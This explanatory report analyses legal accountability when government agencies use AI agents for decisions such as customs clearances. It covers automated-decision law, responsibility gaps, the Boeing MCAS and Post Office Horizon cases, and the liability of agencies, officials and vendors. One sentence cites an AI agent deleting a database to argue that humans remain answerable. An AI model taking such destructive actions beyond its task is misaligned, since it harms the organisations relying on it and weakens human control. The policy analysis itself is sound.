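The Migration Act allows the minister to replace certain computer decisions when the program was not working correctly, but only with decisions that are more favourable to the applicant. This protects people from wrong refusals, but if the program grants a visa it should have refused, the government has to use other powers, such as cancellation.

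Countries also disagree about which decisions a computer may take. Germany's administrative procedure law allows fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the official would have no discretion or room for judgement. In contrast, section 59B of a 2026 Australian government bill on disability insurance would authorise computers to make decisions that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, which seems to respond directly to *Pintarich*. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the amendments moved in the Senate in August, and none concerns automation.

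Australia has no general law on automated government decisions yet. A royal commission recommended one in 2023 after investigating Robodebt, a scheme that used automated income calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, often wrongly. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

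Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) on September 7. It would create a mandatory framework requiring transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), which found that the government had still not committed to such safeguards. From December 10, 2026, a narrower duty will require agencies covered by the Privacy Act to disclose certain automated decisions that use personal information, as MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026) explains.

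Rights of review would do little about wrong clearances, though, unless the final framework also made agencies test a sample of approvals.

### The reasons an agency gives

A court reviewing an agency's decision usually wants to know why the agency made it. In the United States, the leading case is *SEC v Chenery*, which reached the Supreme Court twice. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during a reorganisation. In 1943 the court rejected the legal principles the commission had relied on, and would not uphold the refusal on grounds the commission had not used. The commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result based on its own reasoning, and won in 1947.

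Agencies must therefore give their true reasons and cannot make up plausible ones afterwards, as Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. A customs office that uses an AI agent must therefore store the reasons for the decision when it releases the goods. If a lawyer asks the agent two years later why it cleared the filament, it will produce a new explanation, perhaps using a newer version of the model. Whether even the stored reasoning accurately reflects how the agent decided is a separate, technical question.

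An agency's duty to give reasons without being asked is weakest when it approves something, and wrong clearances are approvals. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires a brief statement of grounds when an agency denies a written application, but has no matching rule for approvals. The European Union's 2013 customs code, which is now being replaced, similarly requires grounds for decisions that go against the applicant. These rules make sense as protection for applicants, but they mean the customs office could release 95,000 shipments a day without recording a reason for any of them, unless some other rule requires a record.

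Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes extending the record to the software. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and a significant change to the model would trigger new procedures. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Such an audit could reveal wrong clearances if it included approved cases. But a court would see the results only if somebody sued, so the proposal depends partly on who is allowed to sue.

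### European and British rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An EU customs office would probably rely on the last exception.

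Article 22 protects only human beings, so it generally doesn't apply to the filament shop's declarations if a limited company owns the shop. It matters more for benefits and background checks, where the applicant is an individual.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a lender turned a woman down after a German credit agency calculated her likelihood of repaying a loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores benefit claims for a government, so the vendor's score could be the decision in law even if an official signed every result.

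The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. A data protection authority could therefore act against an unlawful system even if everyone the system approved was satisfied.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome could help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. An agency that buys an AI agent therefore needs a contract that lets it obtain this information from the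 developer.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state more directly when automated decisions are allowed.

Britain loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in effect since February 2026, allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rules may still apply when an official merely clicks "approve".

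### Who can challenge a wrong clearance?

Many invalid decisions keep their practical effect until a party with a sufficient interest asks a court to set them aside, as Kerr noted in his dissent. The importer of undervalued filament will not ask, so someone else has to bring the challenge, and courts limit who can do so.

A British case from 1981 shows how hard it can be to challenge a government agency's leniency towards someone else in court. Casual workers at London newspapers had avoided tax by collecting wages under false names, and the tax authority agreed not to pursue most of the old debts. A federation of small businesses sued, but the House of Lords held that it lacked a sufficient interest to bring the case, because one taxpayer's affairs are normally not another's concern. Some of the judges would have allowed such a claim if the illegality had been serious enough.

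Competitors have a better chance of being allowed to bring a challenge. A few years later, the chemical company ICI was allowed to challenge the way the authority valued gas for tax purposes, because a low valuation helped its rivals.

US customs law gives an importer's domestic competitors a way to challenge customs decisions. An American manufacturer of filament can ask customs how it classifies imported filament and what duty it charges. If the manufacturer thinks the classification, value or duty is wrong, it can file a petition, and if customs disagrees, it can sue in the Court of International Trade. This could work well against an agent that misreads the same tariff note for every importer, because the manufacturer can challenge the treatment of a whole class of goods. It is much less useful against a single false invoice, because the manufacturer will probably never see it.

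In other fields there may be no competitor. Neighbours can often challenge a building permit because they can see the building, but when a vetting office wrongly clears someone to work with children, the families at risk don't know there was a decision.

Even the agency has limited time to reopen a decision. In the United States, customs generally has 90 days after liquidation, the final assessment of duty, to reopen an entry on its own initiative. After that, the assessment binds the government as well unless the importer protests, although customs can pursue duty lost through fraud or negligence. Auditors and parliamentary committees can still investigate, since they don't need a personal grievance.

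## Why is responsibility hard to place when agency and developer share control?

A law such as Australia's Customs Act can determine who is legally treated as having made a clearance without determining whose conduct caused the error. An auditor will want to know how the error happened, and several organisations may have contributed to it.

### Eight controls over one clearance

The agency and the developer share control when each sets part of what the agent does, so neither alone determines the result. The table lists the main controls over a customs clearance and who usually holds them, though contracts vary.

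| Control | What it affects | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rules | Which tariff code, duty and licences apply to the filament | The legislature, with the agency adding detail |
| Model | How well the agent reads an invoice or a tariff note | The model company |
| Instructions | Which steps the agent takes and when it asks the broker for documents | The integrator, with the agency's approval |
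| Data sources | Which prices, watch lists and trader records the agent consults | The agency and outside data suppliers |
| Risk settings | Which shipments go to an officer or to inspection | The agency |
| Updates | When a new version replaces the old one | The model company and the platform vendor |
| Logs | What evidence remains afterwards | The platform vendor, sometimes the agency |
| Off switch | Whether the agent keeps working | The agency, although its suppliers can also cut off the service |

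The agency and the developer can easily leave testing to each other. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agencies may rely on a provider's general benchmarks instead of testing the system on their own work. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot without enough testing on the city's own work, and the chatbot wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

More parties than the agency expects can also shut off its AI agent. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in 2026, and the company briefly suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. A customs office whose agent ran on one of those models would have lost it without having done anything wrong.

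### One wrong clearance with several causes

Suppose the agent in the invented customs office gives each declaration a risk score from 0 to 100. Shipments that score at or above a cut-off go to physical inspection. Those just below it go to an officer, who reads the agent's summary and has three minutes to object or approve the release. The agent clears the rest alone.

In March the inspection queue grows too long, so the office raises the cut-off from 60 to 70. In April the model company installs a new version. In May a smuggler declares a box of weapon parts as plastic filament. The old model would have scored the declaration 74, mainly because the box weighs too much for the number of spools on the invoice. The new model scores it 66.

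| | Old model: score 74 | New model: score 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Old cut-off: 60 | Inspection | Inspection |
| New cut-off: 70 | Inspection | Officer reads a summary |

With either change alone, the box would still have gone to inspection. With both, it goes to an officer, who sees a summary that leaves out the weight and approves the release.

Everyone involved can offer a truthful defence:

- The office tested the higher cut-off on past declarations and found almost no violations that scored between 60 and 70.
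- The model company found that its new version made fewer mistakes overall, and nobody had told it about the new cut-off.
- The integrator kept the summaries short because the office had asked for something an officer could read in three minutes.
- The officer saw nothing suspicious in the summary, and the office had told her to work from it.

The office's defence is weakest if it knew about the update, because it could have repeated its test with the new model. If the model company changed the model without notice, the company bears much of the blame. The officer has the strongest defence, although only her name is on the approval.

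To work this out, an investigator would need the cut-off that applied in May, the model version, the summary as the officer saw it, and a working copy of the old model. According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis of EU law, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds. The organisation legally required to explain a decision therefore often lacks the evidence to do so. If the model company had retired the old version, nobody could show that it would have scored the box 74.

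### Is there really a responsibility gap?

Governments had this problem long before they had AI agents. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores the choices subordinates made. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats people who did a great deal the same as people who did very little.

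The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines add a new difficulty, which he called a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. If the machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do, so blaming either would be unfair.

His argument works better for single errors than for error rates. Nobody at the customs office could have predicted that the new model would score this particular box 66, but anyone could have predicted that it would score some shipments differently. The office could have measured how many violations slipped below the cut-off as a result. We can fairly blame a manager for skipping that test, even if he or she could not have foreseen this case of smuggling.

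The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. She called that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 fits this pattern. An Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she had less control over the car's design than anyone at the company. The customs officer is in a similar but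 worse position, because paying closer attention to the summary would not have revealed the weight.

Other philosophers deny that any troubling gap exists. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises their "deflationist" view, which holds that existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. In its most practical version, whoever deploys a system answers for it. We hold the makers and users of an autopilot or a medical device morally responsible, not the device itself. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) adds that calling a system "autonomous" can hide human choices. If an agent deletes a database, people trained it, put it into service and gave it permission to delete.

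This reply is convincing about who must answer. The customs office chose to use the agent, so it can't escape questions by pointing to the agent's independence. DeBardeleben accepts this, but worries that liability alone comes too late. It influences an agent only through steps the organisation takes beforehand, such as restricting the agent's powers, keeping evidence and having someone else check its actions. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be its only approver and auditor.

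The two sides are partly discussing different things. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps, including one in culpability, where nobody deserves blame, and one in public accountability, where officials cannot explain a decision to the public. If everyone at the office and the model company had behaved reasonably, perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the weapon parts. The office would still owe parliament an explanation, and it might be unable to give one because its vendor kept poor logs.

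### What the impossibility theorem proves

Tibebu and Shemtaga approach the question mathematically. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares among the people and AI agents involved, and require four things of any fair division:

1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have assigned to the outcome, given what they did and knew.
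3. At least one share is larger than some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem covers loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. Each agent gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independently it forms beliefs. Multiply the two scores for each agent, and call the smallest product in the loop Λ. According to the theorem's main lemma, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop with n members, the shares therefore add up to at most

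n × (1 − Λ)

This total is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. With two agents and one officer, n is 3 and the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. Better audits cannot reduce that gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and an autonomous part, that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that people can foresee an outcome to some degree exactly when they can affect it. The researchers tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and they acknowledge that this confirms the model's internal consistency rather than its fit to real organisations.

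The theorem exempts one-way review, so many agencies would fall outside it. In one of the paper's examples, officials review all the output of four AI systems, which receive no feedback from them during the same round of decisions. The customs office works much the same way. It would come closer to the theorem's conditions if the agent adjusted its scores and summaries as it learned which releases officers approved.

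The second requirement causes a more serious problem. Imagine the customs office with no AI, where officers wrongly clear 1% of declarations. An officer handling a typical file could have foreseen only about a 1% chance of a wrong clearance, so the officer could bear at most about 1% of the responsibility. Five such people could bear at most 5% between them. The rules would leave most of the responsibility for almost any rare mistake unassigned, even in an office that worked entirely on paper. The paper's argument that fair divisions exist below the threshold depends on the probabilities that everyone could have foreseen adding up to at least 100%, which they usually won't for rare errors.

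Accountability doesn't have to be divided into shares, either. A minister and a vendor can each owe parliament a full explanation of the same mistake. Courts can also hold several defendants each liable for the whole of a harm they caused together, a doctrine that Tibebu and Shemtaga mention as a possible model. The theorem is a reason not to expect to divide blame exactly among people who could not foresee the result, but it does not show that an agency cannot answer for its agent.

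### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the United States has let aircraft makers do part of the government's safety work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises a unit inside the company, whose members check designs on the agency's behalf while remaining on the company's payroll. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

There were good reasons for this system. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and the acting head of the FAA told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. US airlines had also built an excellent safety record under the system.

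The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, which it could do repeatedly. It relied on one sensor at a time.

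False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and the crew's handling of the emergency. The US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this test with the FAA.

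The FAA also delegated more of the work as the project went on. By November 2016 it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but that the information was scattered in fragments among too many groups for people to recognise what it meant.

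Members of the unit were in a difficult position because they worked for both Boeing and the regulator. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but was slow to use it. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash. Prosecutors tried one person, a former chief technical pilot accused of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

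In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individual members of a company's unit and to give them FAA advisers. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and supervisors face penalties for interfering with a member's work. Before the FAA delegates work on critical design features, it must also examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. This rule addresses the failure with MCAS, where the FAA relied on an assumption it had not checked.

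After the reform, the unit's members were still on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

The FAA has also tightened and then loosened delegation in response to how well Boeing builds its aircraft. It stopped letting the company issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX jets in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it gave part of that work back, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The arrangement frees inspectors to watch production and lets the agency regularly compare Boeing's findings with its own. A customs office could similarly have officers handle a random share of the agent's routine declarations from start to finish.

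### Post Office Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system named Horizon in its branches. Independent contractors called subpostmasters ran many of those branches, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, so a software error could create a shortfall that existed only in the records.

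The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, which built Horizon, knew before the launch that it could produce such false losses. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known. But the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data "was always accurate", and used that data to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 until 2013. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands more responsible for losses that had never happened. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025.

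Fujitsu held most of the evidence that could have cleared the subpostmasters. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court's main ruling on the software, noted that the Post Office did not operate Horizon itself and had to request detailed audit data from Fujitsu. The parties disputed whether Fujitsu's charges had discouraged such requests. When one subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, disputed her losses, the supposed investigation appeared to consist only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", according to an earlier High Court judgment, an extract of which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published.

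Fujitsu could have checked whether Horizon was causing the losses, but finding a fault would have embarrassed the company and threatened its contract. The Post Office also had reason to accept that Horizon was not to blame, since a fault would have cast doubt on its prosecutions and on money it had already collected.

A Fujitsu engineer also gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2013 a barrister who advised the Post Office warned that the engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew about. The engineer later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained the duties of an expert witness to him. Defendants went to trial without information that both the Post Office and Fujitsu could have provided, whichever organisation was more at fault.

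English courts made this problem worse by presuming that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it does not. A subpostmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed records that only Fujitsu held. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, has called for a review of the presumption, and the Ministry of Justice launched a call for evidence in 2025.

In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Weak controls on remote access and poor logs of reported bugs made the Post Office's position harder to defend, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The Post Office litigation*.

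In both the Horizon and MCAS cases, some people knew about the danger, but their knowledge either did not reach those with the power to act or did not persuade them. Neither system was an unpredictable learning machine of the kind Matthias had in mind. An AI agent can add errors that nobody anticipated, but agencies may more often face the older problem of known dangers that go unaddressed.

Horizon's errors were also unusually visible. Subpostmasters complained almost as soon as the system arrived, organised a campaign in 2009 and had help from members of Parliament, but did not win in court until 2019. Wrong clearances prompt no such complaints, so when a vendor insists that its agent is working properly, the agency may have no reason to doubt the vendor.

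Many questions about individual responsibility remain open. In July, Sir Wyn Williams said that five more volumes of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report were still some months from completion, partly because the people he criticises have a right to respond first (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). The inquiry had not published them by mid-November. By law, it cannot decide whether anyone is criminally or civilly liable, and the police are waiting for its findings before they recommend charges (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, 2026).

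The Post Office still uses a version of Horizon. In June 2026 it had not yet signed part of the contract to replace it, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026). The same month, a parliamentary committee urged Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment to support the subpostmasters, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

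## Who can be made to pay for a wrong clearance?

A wrong clearance usually harms either the government or a stranger. If customs releases under-declared filament, the treasury loses duty, and the government may try to recover it from the trader, the developer or its own official. If customs releases a box of weapon parts and somebody gets shot, the injured person may want to sue the agency as well. The law protects each of these possible payers differently, and whoever suffered the loss often goes uncompensated.

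### The agency

In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for injuries that a federal employee negligently causes at work. The injured person must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and must then prove in court that an employee's carelessness caused the injury and that a private person would be liable under state law for the same conduct.

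An AI agent makes the first step harder because software is not an employee. Contractors don't count either, since Congress excluded them from the Act's definition of a federal agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). The victim would have to trace the release to a careless official, such as the manager who raised the inspection cut-off from 60 to 70 and never retested it after the model changed.

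Even then, the government keeps its immunity for "discretionary functions", which are choices that involve a judgement about public policy. The main precedent for inspections is *United States v Varig Airlines*. In 1973 a Boeing 707 caught fire in flight, and although the pilots landed it, more than 120 people died. LSU's *Discretionary Acts* explains that the airline and survivors blamed the government for certifying the aircraft after a spot-check that left out some items. In 1984 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the immunity covered both the spot-check programme and the work of the inspectors who carried it out. In a passage later quoted in a Justice Department brief, the Court described deciding how closely to supervise private firms as "discretionary regulatory authority of the most basic kind".

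The invented customs office sends 5% of declarations to officers and lets its agent clear the rest. A US court would probably see that percentage, and the cut-off too, as the same kind of choice, because the office had to balance risk against delay and the cost of staff.

The exception has limits, but they have never been easy to predict. A study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, ACUS (1987), found that the Supreme Court had suggested several tests. The court gave a clearer one in 1988, in *Berkovitz v United States*. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family said regulators had licensed it without the required test data and released a batch that failed the safety standard. The court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to break a mandatory rule. The exception also covers only choices based on public policy, so it doesn't cover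 simple carelessness, as a later appeals ruling on OpenJurist explains.

*Berkovitz* is a useful guide because releasing a batch of vaccine is itself a clearance. Suppose the customs office had a binding rule to inspect any box that weighs 20% more than its invoice implies. If staff had set up the agent without that rule, the victim of the weapon parts would have a much better case. Unfortunately, this gives agencies a reason to write vague rules, because an office that tells staff to inspect "where appropriate" is safer from lawsuits than one that sets a specific threshold.

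A separate exception bars claims that arise from assessing or collecting taxes and customs duties, or from customs officers detaining goods. It would probably bar a suit by a filament maker over sales lost to an under-taxed rival. It applies less clearly to the shooting victim, whose complaint is that customs failed to detain something.

Other governments can sometimes collect where citizens can't. EU countries collect customs duties largely on behalf of the EU budget, and the European Commission took Britain to court for releasing Chinese clothes and shoes between 2011 and 2017 at implausibly low declared values. The EU's anti-fraud office had recommended checking shipments priced below set thresholds. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Britain had failed to apply effective controls and was liable for lost duty, though it rejected part of the Commission's calculation. Britain later paid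 more than £2 billion, including interest. Unlike most victims, the Commission had access to trade data from the whole bloc and a legal right to the money.

### The official

The shooting victim usually cannot sue the customs officer personally. A 1988 statute turns a claim for a federal employee's negligence at work into a claim against the government. A 1991 ruling confirmed that this applies even when an exception to the government's liability then defeats the claim, so the victim may have nobody in government to sue.

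The government can demand money from some of its own staff. In the US, a certifying officer confirms that a payment is legal and correct before the treasury makes it. If the payment turns out to be improper, the officer can owe the government the full amount, even if they gained nothing from it. The government doesn't have to prove that the officer was careless. This rule applies to officers who certify benefits, invoices or refunds of duty, but not to those who only release goods.

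The officer can ask for relief by showing that they relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth through reasonable diligence. GAO, the audit office of Congress, grants this relief, although the executive branch's lawyers concluded in 1991 that GAO had no constitutional power to do so.

A second form of relief suits high-volume work better. An agency head can adopt a statistical sampling procedure for small payments, so that staff audit only a sample. GAO has used a ceiling of $2,500 for such payments. An officer who follows the procedure in good faith isn't liable for errors in payments outside the sample, provided that the agency tries to recover the money.

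Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 payments of $400 in a month. Staff audit 300 at random and find three that are wrong, or 1%. That suggests about 100 wrong payments, worth $40,000, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only three errors. The office can compare that loss with the cost of auditing every payment. The certifying officer can't be made to pay for errors in the 9,700 payments nobody audited.

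Relying on an AI agent alone probably would not qualify. An agent that reads all 10,000 claims and picks out suspicious ones has not taken a random sample, so its picks can't show how many errors remain in the rest. But the office could have the agent review the claims first, then have people audit a random sample of everything it approved. That would fit the purpose of the statute, which Congress wrote long before AI agents existed, and would also measure the agent's error rate.

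For larger payments, the officer would have to show reasonable diligence. GAO accepted in the 1970s that officers can't check every payment a computer prepares, but wanted someone to review the system at least once a year and after major changes. An officer would have trouble meeting that standard if the vendor updates the model every month and the officer has seen no test results since launch.

### The developer

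If the agent loses the agency money, the obvious claim is for breach of contract. The agency must prove what the vendor promised, that the agent fell short of it, and how much this cost. Suppose the invented office's roughly 173,000 wrong clearances a year each lose an average of $60 in duty, and the contract limits damages to one year's fees, or $3 million. The office would lose about $10.4 million in a year and could recover at most $3 million of it under the contract.

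173,000 × $60 = $10.38 million

The office could recover at most 29% of its loss. It might recover nothing if the vendor had promised 99.5% accuracy, because the agent achieved exactly that. Standard US federal terms for commercial purchases also exclude consequential damages for defects in work the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise, and a vendor could argue that lost duty falls under this exclusion.

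Those limits don't bind people outside the contract. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, notes that courts may also be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent. The shooting victim could therefore sue the developer for negligence or a defective product. The victim would have to prove that the defect caused the shooting, even though a smuggler and a gunman also contributed. A competitor who only lost sales would usually fail, because courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

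Contractors have their own defence if they did what the government told them to do. It began with *Yearsley*, a 1940 case in which a company building dikes in the Missouri River for the government washed away almost 100 acres of farmland. The company was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court made this defence less useful for avoiding a trial. GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, faced a lawsuit for making detainees clean common areas without pay. It argued that it shared the government's immunity and so could appeal before trial. The court held that *Yearsley* provides a defence on the merits, and that a contractor whose defence is rejected must wait until the case ends to appeal. A vendor may therefore have to hand over evidence and go through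 a trial, which could reveal how its agent works.

Two months later, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a soldier injured in a bombing at a US base in Afghanistan could proceed with a claim against Fluor, a military contractor. The attacker worked for a Fluor subcontractor. Fluor was supposed to escort him around the base but did not, and the army found Fluor primarily responsible. The majority held that the defence covers a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the lawsuit is about.

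The majority also reviewed an older test for defective equipment, from a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch. Under that test, the manufacturer isn't liable if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers. The defense generally doesn't cover stock products. A general-purpose AI model is close to a stock product, and an agency that buys one has probably never approved specifications for how it compares an invoice with a parcel's weight.

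The weapon parts in the invented office got through because of several choices, and the defence would apply to them differently.

| What contributed to the release | Did the agency direct it? | Would the defence help the contractor? |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off rose from 60 to 70 | Yes | Probably |
| The summary left out the weight | It asked for short summaries, but not for this omission | Unclear |
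| The new model scored the box 66 instead of 74 | No | Probably not |

In his *Hencely* dissent, Justice Alito argued that Fluor was likely to defend itself by blaming the military, which would put secret documents and military judgements before a court. A customs vendor would similarly blame the agency's risk settings, which the agency would not want smugglers to read. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could respond by giving contractors more protection or by writing the majority's limits into law.

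### European rules for products and AI systems

The European Union's product liability directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and holds the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness. The claimant must still prove a defect, harm and a link between them. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

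Several other provisions suit AI agents. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce and cannot limit its liability to victims by contract. An agency that substantially modifies an agent outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. A smuggler's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

But the directive compensates only people, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Purely financial loss doesn't count, so neither a customs authority owed unpaid duty nor a competitor who lost sales can claim under it. The shooting victim could try to claim, but would have to persuade a court that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect from customs software.

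The EU AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't create a right to compensation. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority, as a benefits office would. Providers of high-risk systems must test and document them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. An agency becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it.

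The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030. Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is a high-risk use, but clearing goods probably isn't, because a recital in the Act excludes the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from the high-risk category for law enforcement. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies.

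The Act can still help a victim indirectly. If a provider broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the victim suffered, a court applying the product liability directive must presume the product was defective. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Does autonomy excuse anyone?

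Regulators in Britain and the United States have recently rejected the idea that companies can blame an autonomous agent. On October 30, 2026, the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for consumers. The statement explains how existing law applies to these agents, according to *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) from the DRCF, the forum through which the four regulators cooperate. In November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that sell such agents (DRCF, 2026).

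A shop that uses a personal agent to file its customs declaration should not expect the agent's autonomy to excuse an error. The statement settles much less about what a customs office owes when it uses its own agent. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, points out that the regulators focus mainly on consumers, and knows of no published government position on how public services will deal with citizens' agents.

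The data protection regulator is the most relevant of the four because it also supervises public bodies. In October it warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). A benefits office has the same duties towards claimants' data. But a wrong clearance can lose public money without breaking any data protection rule.

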